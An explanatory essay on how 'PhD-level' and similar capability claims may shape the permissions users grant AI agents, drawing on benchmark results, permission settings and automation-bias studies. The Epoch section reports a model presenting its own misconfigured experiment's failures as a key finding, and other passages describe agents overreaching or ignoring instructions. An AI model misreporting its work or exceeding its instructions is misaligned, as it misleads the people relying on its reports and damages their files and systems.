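# How expert-level capability claims shape how much authority users delegate to AI agents

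## What is an expert-level claim, and what is delegated authority?

AI companies often describe their language models as equal to trained human experts. Many of these models now work as AI agents, which use software tools to do things like run commands, edit files, send email or make payments. Users must decide how much an agent may do without asking. The concern is that users who believe a company's claim that its model is an expert will give the model more freedom than its abilities warrant.

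Suppose a programmer reads that a new model is "PhD-level" and installs a coding agent that runs on it. The first task is to tidy an old project by deleting unused files and running the tests. The programmer can have the agent ask for approval before each command, which may mean dozens of interruptions, or let it run freely while they do something else. Even a real doctorate would be weak evidence that its holder can tell an unused file from the only copy of last year's invoices. The "PhD-level" label may still influence the programmer's choice, but whether it does is an empirical question.

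### Agents, tool calls and permission settings

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, a survey of 21 permission systems, use "AI agent" for a system that combines a language model with other software to call and run external tools. A language model alone only produces text, but in an agent some of that text is a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs, such as the command line and an instruction to delete a certain folder. A surrounding program reads the request, carries it out and returns the result to the model, which writes its next request, and this repeats until the task ends. Permission checks happen after the model makes a request and before the program carries it out. The program can run the call, refuse it, pass it to a second model for review or ask the user to decide.

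Commercial products bundle these possibilities into settings. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a manual page for the coding agent Claude Code, lists six of them. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the corresponding page for its coding agent Codex, distinguishes two controls. The sandbox limits what the agent's commands can reach, such as which folders they can change and whether they can use the network. The approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask.

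| Setting | What the agent does without asking | In Claude Code | In Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask each time | Reads files | Manual mode | Read-only sandbox |
| Allow listed actions | Runs the actions on a list, and asks about the rest or refuses them | "Don't ask" mode, or allow rules on top of another mode | "Untrusted" approval policy |
| Auto-approve with a reviewer | Runs most actions unless a second model blocks them | Auto mode | Auto-review, for requests that would cross the sandbox boundary |
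| Auto-approve everything | Runs nearly every action | Bypass-permissions mode | Full access |
| Isolated environment | Works within fixed limits on files and network | Sandbox or container, together with any mode | Workspace sandbox |

Unlike the other rows, isolation limits the damage an agent can do rather than how often it must ask. An agent in a disposable container, with a copy of the project and no network access, can act without asking and still never reach the real invoices. This is why Anthropic recommends its bypass mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines. Using the mode elsewhere is risky, and the first time a user starts it interactively, Anthropic shows a dialog in which the user must accept responsibility for whatever the agent does unchecked.

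### Trust, reliance, delegation and authority

People use the word "trust" for several different things, which the programmer's clean-up job can illustrate. Trust is the programmer's belief or feeling that the agent will identify the dead files correctly. Reliance is acting on a system's output, whatever one says about trusting it, as when the programmer asks for a list of dead files and deletes them by hand without checking them. Delegation is handing over the decision, as when the programmer tells the agent to decide for itself which files to delete. Authority is what the agent may do without asking again, and it consists of individual permissions, such as permission to delete files in one folder.

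The task a user delegates can be much smaller than the authority they grant. A programmer who asks an agent to do one small clean-up under a bypass setting gives it authority over most of the computer. The extra authority matters only if the agent overreaches (acts beyond what the user asked for or allowed) or makes an ordinary mistake somewhere the task didn't require it to go.

The authority users give an agent also doesn't have to match their trust in it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour, so a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it highly. Similarly, a programmer who thinks an agent is careless may let it run every command because the deadline is tonight, or because it is working on a throwaway copy where mistakes do no harm. A record of the programmer's settings might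 look identical in both cases, even though only the first choice is risky. Users can also trust an agent highly and still give it little authority. In organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, sessions start in Manual mode by default, however highly the staff think of the model.

So a survey answer about trust cannot replace a measurement of authority. Similarly, Raees and Papangelis find that measures of trust in research on AI advice do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately, accepting its correct advice and rejecting its errors. They reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, 20 of them with novices as participants. All the experiments concern people who make decisions with an AI's help, which is different from giving software the power to act.

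Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. Language models do very well on some tasks and fail on others that look no harder, so trust has to be calibrated for each task. The programmer may be right to trust the agent with the tests but not with the deletions. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid, or to stop checking it, even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. This bias can undermine the most cautious setting in the table, because a user who presses "yes" without reading is effectively using auto-approve.

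### Three kinds of expert-level claim

An expert-level claim is a statement, made by a developer or seller or in a benchmark headline, that a model performs as well as a trained human expert. These claims vary a lot in what evidence, if any, could disprove them.

The best-known expert-level claim came at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared GPT-3 to a high school student and GPT-4 to a college student, and said GPT-5 was the first model that felt like talking to an expert in any topic, "like a PhD-level expert". The BBC quoted him in *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. Altman had described how a conversation felt, which no test could refute, but the headline presented his remark as a level the product had reached. A month before the launch, Elon Musk had gone further and called the chatbot Grok "better than PhD level in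 everything". Carissa Véliz, of the Institute for Ethics in AI, told the BBC that the GPT-5 launch might be mostly marketing.

OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5 promised expert-level answers to a very large audience. *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet* (Goldman, 2025) reports that ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users and that OpenAI gave all of them the new model free. At the same launch, OpenAI said that Pro subscribers would soon be able to connect Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Contacts, so that ChatGPT could draw on them during chats. Users therefore heard about the expertise and the access together, although ChatGPT would only be able to read from these accounts and not yet act in them.

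When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under that definition, Brockman's statement is an expert-level claim about most occupations at once, though he left users to judge whether Astra qualifies.

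Benchmark headlines are at least based on a test, a fixed set of tasks on which models are scored and compared. In December 2025, for example, Dataconomy reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached expert-level scores on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks. Other headlines mention a human job level without comparing the model to people at that level. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had the highest score of any model on a finance benchmark "for senior-level reasoning". "Senior-level" describes the test, so a model can outscore every other model on it and still fall short of a senior analyst. GPT-5's launch was similarly ambiguous. Goldman reported that it beat other OpenAI models across more than 40 occupations, which a hasty reader could easily take to mean that it beat lawyers and engineers.

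A headline score is also chosen from among several results. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports in its first paragraph that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. Much further down, among the results for professional work, it reports a score of 41.4% on a test called AutomationBench. The two percentages are not on the same scale, and 41.4% was still well ahead of the rival models in the table. But a user about to let the model automate something would probably learn more from the AutomationBench score than from the FrontierMath one.

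Product names and job titles are the vaguest kind of expert-level claim. OpenAI sells "ChatGPT Work" and Anthropic sells "Claude Cowork". On the product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic calls the model its "strongest lead agent" and says it has "strong architectural judgment" and can run ambiguous engineering work for days. A name like "Cowork" makes no claim that anyone could check, but it presents the software as a colleague, and people seldom ask a colleague to check with them before every small action.

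Some recent claims go beyond expertise and mention delegation directly. In the English wording that 9to5Google quotes, OpenAI told Astra users that "you can delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". A page for business customers, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra: The next generation in intelligence for work*, advertises "unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment" and adds that companies need confidence in how an AI will act before they give it access to their systems. It then describes controls that let a team start with a limited configuration and expand access over time. "Judgment" here can mean skill at the task, which a doctorate or a benchmark score suggests, or staying within bounds, which neither of them measures. OpenAI uses separate safety tests to support the claim that Astra stays within bounds, but a reader who remembers only "PhD-level" has no reason to know that the two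 meanings needed separate evidence.

### From claim to harm, and the other explanations

The hypothesis is that an expert-level claim raises users' belief in a model's ability, which leads them to rely on it more, grant it broader permissions, and suffer more harm as a result. The programmer reads "PhD-level", comes to believe that the model seldom errs, begins to accept its work unchecked, switches off the permission prompts, and loses the invoices. The loss counts against the broad permission only if a narrower one would have prevented it. The effect of a claim can also weaken from one step to the next. If, to use invented numbers, a claim raised belief in half of its readers and a fifth of those changed their settings as a result, it would explain broader permissions for one reader in ten. Permissions may also affect belief, since someone who has let an agent run freely for a month without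 an accident will tend to think better of it.

Users may grant broad permissions for several reasons that don't depend on advertising, the most obvious being their own experience with an agent. If experience were the main cause, users would delegate more authority as they spent more hours with an agent, regardless of what its maker announced.

Users can also delegate authority because they are tired of prompts, even if they don't think highly of the model. Michael and Roesner cite earlier research in which people overwhelmed by prompts often granted too much. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, though this figure includes both careless approvals and careful approvals of harmless commands. When Claude Code asks about a shell command, the options can include approving it and switching to auto mode, which gives tired users a way to avoid further prompts.

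Defaults can give an agent authority without any decision from the user. When Anthropic introduced auto mode in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, developers had to turn it on themselves. By September 2026 it was the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and Anthropic has since made it the built-in default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. A programmer who installs the agent today and changes nothing therefore grants it broad authority, supervised by a second model, without judging whether the agent is an expert. An expert-level claim could matter here only by discouraging the programmer from switching back to Manual.

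Employers can also make a worker's mode setting a poor guide to what the worker believes. A manager who expects twice the output leaves little time for reading prompts, and an administrator can set the starting mode for a whole organisation or remove auto mode entirely.

Users may delegate more authority because the models have improved, and this is the hardest explanation to separate from the effect of expert-level claims. OpenAI tested its models on difficult business scenarios in which an agent might delete data or share a dashboard too widely. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra produced unintended outcomes in 2.4% of cases, compared with 22.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If gains of that size carry over to ordinary work, users who loosen their settings may be adjusting their trust to match the models' reliability. Because companies announce the better model and the bolder claim on the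 same day, a rise in permissions after a launch fits both explanations equally well. To tell them apart, researchers have to hold the model fixed and vary the capability framing, meaning what people are told about a system's ability before they use it.

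## How much authority would an expert-level score justify?

Suppose the programmer with the untidy project reads an expert-level claim, and it is true that professionals rated the model's work as highly as their own. How much the agent should do without asking still depends on what the professionals compared and what the agent could damage.

GDPval is a good benchmark for this question because it compares models directly with experienced professionals on the kind of work those professionals do. Few expert-level claims have better evidence behind them, so if a high GDPval score justifies only limited authority, the label "PhD-level" alone justifies less.

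### How GDPval compares models with professionals

OpenAI released *GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, in September 2025. It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, software developers and concierges, from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. In each sector, the researchers chose the occupations with the largest total wages among those in which at least 60% of the work is digital.

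They then recruited people with at least four years in one of these occupations (the average was 14) to turn pieces of their own work into test tasks. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, the finished work the professional produced. Other people reviewed every task at least three times. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and OpenAI made 220 of them public. A public task takes a professional an average of 404 minutes (nearly seven hours), and that time is worth about $361 at median wages.

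In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write the procedure for booking the club's guest residences. The concierge works from a list of steps and a set of screenshots, and produces a PDF for the other concierges to follow.

A model receives the same request and files as the professional. A grader from the same occupation then ranks the two unlabeled deliverables, which takes over an hour on average. For the public tasks, the researchers sampled each model three times per task and gave each sample to three graders, making 1,980 comparisons per model. The headline score is the share of comparisons in which the grader thought the model's deliverable was better than the professional's (a win) or as good (a tie).

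Reporting this score to a decimal place overstates its precision. Two human graders agreed only 71% of the time. Graders could also sometimes guess which deliverable came from a model, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Ties count in the model's favour, so a score of 50% is slightly below parity. If 10% of comparisons were ties, a model scoring 50% would win 40% of the time and lose 50%.

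In the first results, from September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, with professionals rating its work better than or as good as the human's 47.6% of the time. CoinGeek reported that GPT-5 scored 38.8%, so professionals preferred the human's work to GPT-5's about six times in ten. Altman had compared GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert the month before.

Scores then rose quickly. Arora's review of the benchmark, *GDPVAL* (2025), reports 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The *GDPval* slides that Patwardhan and colleagues presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026 show the top model at roughly 74%. This was probably GPT-5.2 Pro, which Aigazine lists at 74.1%.

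GDPval has since become less prominent. OpenAI published dozens of results with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but no GDPval score. The next month Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that runs its own tests of models, dropped its GDPval-based test from its main index. The newest models would presumably score above 74%, but a higher win rate would have the same gaps.

### What a win rate leaves out

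A win rate does not show how bad the losses are. Patwardhan and colleagues had a second group of experts rate some of GPT-5's losing deliverables. The experts most often judged the work usable but weaker than the human's. In 23% of ratings, the second expert disagreed with the first and preferred the model's version. About 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". The catastrophic ones, about 3% of all ratings, were for work that was harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud.

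GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so these shares imply that roughly 18% of its deliverables were unfit for use and just under 2% were catastrophic. If a model with a 74% score had the same mix of losses, about 7.5% of its deliverables would be unfit for use and 0.8% catastrophic. But the mix may well have changed. A better model might lose only on fine points, or its remaining errors might be the hardest to notice.

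A model can also win more often without becoming safer. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points with a prompt that told it to check its files thoroughly, mostly for formatting faults such as cut-off text. Tidier slides improve the product, but they aren't evidence that the model gives fewer wrong diagnoses.

Some severe errors are omissions that a client would never notice. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work, includes the case of Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that either date would keep a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but did not mention that she would lose it if the sale slipped past the end of August 2027. Surge AI sells data and testing to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in hard tests, but the omission is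 easy to verify.

GDPval also doesn't test how a model acts inside live systems. The model that writes the golf club's booking procedure never makes or cancels a booking, and its PDF has no effect until a person reads it. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that involve personal data, proprietary software, unwritten know-how or communication with other people. An agent with access to someone's email and files encounters all four in ordinary work.

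The requests in GDPval are also much more complete than the ones agents usually get, such as "Tidy this project." When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find a figure in the files, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context.

EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test that is closer to the conditions agents work in. It put 18 models through simulated nine-hour workdays in which their responsibilities changed and they had to follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the other models stayed below 20%. Models with similar scores on knowledge tests may therefore score very differently on this one. Even the best model failed about three days in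 ten, although a failed day can mean unfinished work rather than damage.

GDPval only partly tests whether an agent stays within its instructions. According to the ICLR slides, failure to follow instructions was the most common problem across the models. In GDPval this usually meant a missing file or the wrong format, which takes someone an hour to fix. But a coding agent that ignores an instruction to leave the invoices folder alone may delete the invoices. GDPval also can't show whether a model would do more than the user asked, because the model has nothing outside the task that it could change. Developers measure that with separate tests.

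Finally, a score measures a model together with the software around it. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the model must work out. Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls. OpenAI argues that its set-up better matches real-world performance, which may be true for people who use OpenAI's own products. Someone who runs Astra inside another company's agent can't assume that the 99.9% score applies.

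### Uneven competence in late 2026

Still, "PhD-level" is now too modest for some tasks, because AI systems have contributed to results that most people with doctorates in the subject never match. GPT-6 Astra, for example, helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other. The best known bound had been 246 for more than a decade, until the mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered it to 240. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

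Strength in one field is a poor guide to strength in another. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits that index by subject. Astra came first overall, with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics. In software engineering, it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. A programmer who chose Astra because of the headlines about mathematics would have picked the weaker of the two for programming.

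New versions can also be worse at particular tasks. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November alongside the more expensive GPT-6.2 Astra, scored two points higher than its predecessor on the firm's general index but three points lower on its index for coding agents. The main cause of the drop was a 14-point fall on one component test, where Sol was more likely to leave key facts out of its answers. A user who loosens an agent's permissions after an upgrade because the new model is smarter overall may be giving it more authority over a task it now does worse.

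The choice of tasks can move a headline score even further. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) built a benchmark from the fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, such as chip design and quantitative trading. At the start of November, the best model scored 12%. GPT-6.2 Astra took the lead later that month, though in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) called it bad at software engineering. A score of 12% on GDPx is compatible with 74% on GDPval because the GDPx tasks are much harder and GDPval only measures whether the model's work is as good as one professional's.

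Epoch AI has tried a stricter comparison, using its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on the requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet, where 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. The October round covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a person had submitted it.

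One of the errors is particularly relevant to delegation. Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A manager who read only the final report would have been misled and had no reason to suspect it.

The November round included newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher, although the two score about the same on the index. Two Claude models did meet the contractor standard for analysing a data centre.

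The Epoch tests are small and reflect what one research organisation wants from its staff. They also understate progress somewhat, because Epoch removes tasks that models have mastered. It dropped a basic charting task after Fable 5.1 began to produce acceptable charts at the first attempt most of the time, and it now partly automates that work. I think Epoch was right to watch a model do this one kind of task well, repeatedly, before handing it over.

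Another weakness is that models guess when they do not know the answer. Artificial Analysis measures how often they do this on factual questions across a broad range of topics. At their highest effort settings, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed in 59% of such cases and GPT-6.2 Sol in 55%. These rates exclude questions the model answered correctly, so if Astra got 60 out of 100 questions right, it would answer about 24 of the other 40 wrongly and decline to answer 16. Astra ranks second among all models for factual knowledge. Guessing has little effect on the headline ranking because it makes up only 5% of the firm's general index.

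A wrong guess in a chat gives the user a false sentence, which they may not believe, but an agent that guesses which of two folders holds the old files may delete the wrong one. The test doesn't show how often this happens, because answering trivia is unlike working in a folder that the agent can inspect. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra asks questions when the answer could change the outcome, and waits for the user before consequential decisions. If it does so reliably, it will guess less often when acting than when answering trivia.

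Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges that Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He thinks its remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or hallucinations. Users presumably find them harder to anticipate too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder for testers to measure.

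### When is a check worth its cost?

A user who can't predict where an agent will fail can still decide which actions to check. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, L the loss if it is, c the cost of a check, and r the share of harmful actions that a check catches. Without a check, the user loses p × L on average. With one, the average loss is (1 − r) × p × L, plus the cost c. Checking is therefore worthwhile when p × r × L, the average loss it prevents, is greater than c.

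Suppose, for illustration, that a check costs $0.50, which is 30 seconds for someone whose time is worth $60 an hour, and catches 70% of harmful actions. If the agent might put a file in the wrong place and cost the user $20, a check is worth its cost only when the probability of that mistake is above 0.50 / (0.7 × 20), or about 3.6%. If the same agent might send $50,000 to the wrong account, the same check is worth its cost when the probability is above about 0.0014%, or one in 70,000.

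The rule also gives the largest loss worth leaving unchecked at each level of reliability, which is c / (p × r).

| Chance that an action is harmful | Loss above which a $0.50 check pays |
|---|---|
| 10% | $7 |
| 1% | $71 |
| 0.1% | $714 |
| 0.01% | $7,143 |

A more reliable model therefore justifies more authority. If an agent errs a tenth as often, it can go unchecked on actions with ten times as much at stake. But an expert-level score can be evidence about only one of the four quantities, p, and a win rate isn't even an estimate of p. A dull report counts as a loss even though it harms nobody, and an excellent report could count as a win even if the agent deleted a database while producing it.

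Even a perfect score would put only a loose upper limit on p. If a model did nothing harmful in any of GDPval's 220 public tasks, and each task counted as one action, the result would show with 95% confidence that p is below about 1.4%. A model with that error rate would still complete all 220 tasks without harm one time in 20. At 1.4%, a check is worth its cost for any action that could lose more than about $53. Showing with the same confidence that p is below the threshold for the $50,000 payment would take about 210,000 harmless trials in a row.

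Small risks also add up over a long job. If each action has a 0.1% chance of being harmful and an agent takes 200 independent actions, the chance of at least one harmful action is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. Checking all 200 would cost $100 and reduce this to about 6%. If every action put only $20 at risk, the checks would save an average of $2.80, far less than they cost. If ten of the actions could each cost $50,000, checking just those ten would cost $5 and save an average of $350.

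Harmful actions are rarely independent. An agent that has misunderstood which files are old may delete 50 wrong files in a row. This clustering raises the chance of a job with no harmful actions above 18%, but it makes a bad job much worse. The share of errors that a check catches, r, can also change. Someone who has approved 150 harmless commands will probably read the next one less carefully, and if r falls to 0.1, checking the $20 action is worth its cost only when p is above 25%. The rule also treats L as the user's own loss. When an agent emails a client's records to the wrong person, much of the loss falls on the client, so a user who counts only their own losses will check too little.

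Checks on whole pieces of work cost far more than $0.50. In GDPval, an expert took 109 minutes on average to review a model's deliverable, which is $86 worth of time. GPT-5 produced its deliverables about 90 times faster than the professionals did. But once Patwardhan and colleagues added the time to review each deliverable and redo the unsatisfactory ones, an expert using GPT-5 was only 1.12 times as fast as one working alone. If the win rate were 74% and nothing else changed, their formula would make the expert about 1.85 times as fast. Users therefore get most of the advertised speed only if they don't check, which strongly tempts them to stop checking. Patwardhan and colleagues also note that their calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

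### Human experts also make mistakes

Holding agents to this standard may seem unfair, because human experts make mistakes too. Companies give a new accountant access to their bank accounts without knowing that accountant's value of p.

This argument has some merit. The GDPval cost estimates include time to review the model's work but none to review the professional's, although Patwardhan and colleagues say that such reviews are common. The estimates also don't account for the possibility that the professional's work was unsatisfactory. The checking rule is the same for people and software. If an agent makes fewer harmful mistakes at a task than the person who does it now, and the stakes and the checks are the same, there is no good reason to check only the agent.

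Employers don't give experts unlimited access. In many companies, the accountant who prepares a payment cannot also approve it, and a large payment needs a second signature. Developers often need a colleague to review their code before it goes live. A brilliant lawyer doesn't get the payroll password, because the job doesn't require it. These limits depend much more on what could go wrong than on how clever the person is. Treating an agent like an expert would therefore mean giving it narrow access, not letting it run every command unchecked.

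Employers also know more about an expert than the quality of one piece of work. Before professionals could write tasks for GDPval, OpenAI required them to have a record of recognition, promotion and management responsibility, and to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. A model's GDPval score reflects only the quality of its work samples.

A track record is also better evidence about a person than about a model, because an agent's maker may replace the underlying model overnight. The replacement can be worse at some of the work, as GPT-6.2 Sol was. Human abilities tend to come together, so an employer can usually assume that someone who proves theorems about prime numbers can follow a filing rule. That assumption is unsafe with models. A model's blind spot can also affect everyone who uses it, whereas an accountant's affects one company. A second copy of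 the model may not catch the error. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

Liability also matters. A careless expert can lose a job or a licence, which is a reason to be careful, and the client can sometimes recover losses from the expert or an insurer. An agent has no licence to lose, and though its maker could accept liability, Anthropic, for example, makes users of Claude Code's bypass mode accept responsibility for what the agent does.

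Agents are easier to test than new employees. An accountant would not agree to process the same batch of invoices 80 times so that the employer could count the mistakes, but an agent can do it overnight on copies. For the $20 file errors, 83 varied trials without a harmful action would show, with 95% confidence, that p is below the 3.6% threshold. The programmer could run the clean-up on copies of old projects, let the agent delete files without asking if nothing goes wrong, and repeat the trials when the model changes.

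## How did people respond to earlier machines presented as capable?

A check is more useful the more errors the checker would catch. Psychologists measured this in the 1990s with computers that advised pilots, and researchers later studied baggage-screening aids and cars that can steer themselves. Each machine did one narrow job, so the results can't show how people treat AI agents today, but they do suggest what to look for. A few of the experiments also tested what happens when people hear that a machine is an "expert".

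### Following wrong advice and missing what the aid misses

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on two errors that make up automation bias. A commission error is following a machine's wrong advice. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the machine did not flag it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty undergraduates used a simple flight simulator on a desktop computer. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marked point. Eight flights of about eight minutes each included 100 of these events in total.

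Half the students also had an automated aid, which announced events and recommended which button to press. The researchers told them that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid then failed to announce six events, and six other times it recommended an action that the gauges or map contradicted.

The aided students missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without an aid missed only 3%, so having the aid made people much less watchful. The aided students also followed 65% of the false recommendations. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one followed none.

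They caught about 35% of the aid's wrong recommendations, although the correct information was on the same screen. If a programmer caught an agent's harmful commands at the same rate, a $0.50 check on an action that could cost $20 would be worthwhile only if more than about 7% of such actions were harmful. For someone who catches 70%, the threshold would be about 3.6%.

Students who had the aid still responded correctly to more of the 100 events, about 89 compared with about 84 for students without it. People can therefore do better overall with a machine's help and still make errors that they would rarely make alone.

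On average, the students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so overrating the aid doesn't explain why they followed it. For the hypothesis about expert-level claims, this means that people can rely on a machine too much without overestimating its ability. A better predictor was whether students felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task. Those who felt this more strongly followed more of the false recommendations (a correlation of 0.66).

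Experienced pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a cockpit display showed a false engine fire message. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would show a real fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire after the flight, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, so their answers suggested more caution than they had shown in the simulator.

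Skitka told the magazine that people like to take short cuts and wonder why they should bother to monitor a computer that will always get it right. She and her colleagues also thought that people make less effort when they share a task with a machine, as they do in a group, and that some treat the computer as an authority. Of these explanations, only the last leaves much room for a claim of expert-level ability to affect how people behave.

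### Training, reminders and expertise

Skitka's group tried several remedies in a second experiment, with 144 students. Some students flew in pairs so that a co-pilot could help watch the instruments. Some saw the word "Verify" next to every recommendation. In training, the researchers told one group that it could check the aid's recommendations and another that it must, and taught a third about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

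None of these measures reduced omission errors. The co-pilot and the "Verify" label didn't reduce commission errors either, and the order to check made no reliable difference. Only teaching students about the errors reduced commission errors. Students taught this way followed an average of 2.59 of the six false recommendations, compared with 3.84 for those with the ordinary training.

A "Verify" label on every recommendation is a lot like a permission prompt before every command. Because every recommendation had the label, the students had no more reason to check a false one than a true one. A prompt that appeared only before risky actions might work better, though Skitka's group did not test this.

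Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Skitka's results fit this conclusion if "prevent" means eliminate, since even the best-trained students followed 43% of the false recommendations. But the training cut their commission errors by about a third, which would be well worth having if it lasted.

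Parasuraman and Manzey also found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that practice alone does not solve the problem. Many people use an agent so that they can do something else while it works. The programmer who answers email during the clean-up divides their attention much as the students did with the joystick, and will probably miss more as a result.

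Expertise has more complicated effects than the review's conclusion might suggest. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (2019) compares certified airport screeners with novices. The screeners followed the automated aid's advice more often, but they also detected more threats, and they detected about as many without the aid as with it. So frequent agreement with a machine isn't always a sign of automation bias, since an expert may have looked at the bag and seen the same threat.

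### What an "expert" label did

Skitka's group described the aid's reliability in much the same way to every aided student, so their study can't show whether a label changes behaviour. Researchers have to give people the same advice under different labels to test that.

*The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust* (Spain, 2009) describes an early study in which Dijkstra (1999) asked people to decide the sentences in three law cases. Participants had an attorney's notes, which were always right, and advice from a computerised "expert system", which was always wrong. They relied too much on the computer. But Dijkstra had no comparison group with a less impressive system, so the word "expert" may have made no difference.

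Poornima Madhavan and Douglas Wiegmann ran experiments on what they called "pedigree". Participants completed 200 trials of a simulated baggage-screening task, in which they had to stop any bag that contained contraband, with help from an adviser. The researchers varied whether the adviser was a human or a machine, whether it was described as a "novice" or an "expert", and whether its advice was right 70% or 90% of the time. Because a "novice" machine and an "expert" machine could be equally accurate, this is the closest early test of an expert-level claim.

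According to Spain's account of results published by Madhavan and Wiegmann in 2007, participants trusted a machine presented as an expert more than one presented as a novice. When the machine was right 70% of the time, they also followed the "expert" more often at first. But as they learned how accurate it was, their behavior changed, and by the end they followed the "novice" more often and judged it more reliable. When the machine was right 90% of the time, they still judged the "expert" more reliable.

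Labeling the machine an expert increased reliance at the start but reduced it later, once the machine had made enough mistakes. A machine that is 70% accurate gives about 60 wrong answers in 200 trials, and one that is 90% accurate gives about 20. People seem to have forgiven 60 mistakes more readily when the machine was labeled a novice than when it was labeled an expert.

In her dissertation, *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization*, Madhavan (2005) reports that participants depended more on a novice machine than on a novice human. But once the "expert" machine made errors, they relied on it significantly less than on a human expert. Yet they said throughout that they trusted machines more than humans.

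Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, had already found a similar drop in trust. Students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain with the help of an automated aid. They at first assumed the aid was trustworthy, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids. Telling them why the aid might err restored their trust and made them rely on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted. A company that explains its model's weaknesses could therefore increase users' reliance on the model without improving it.

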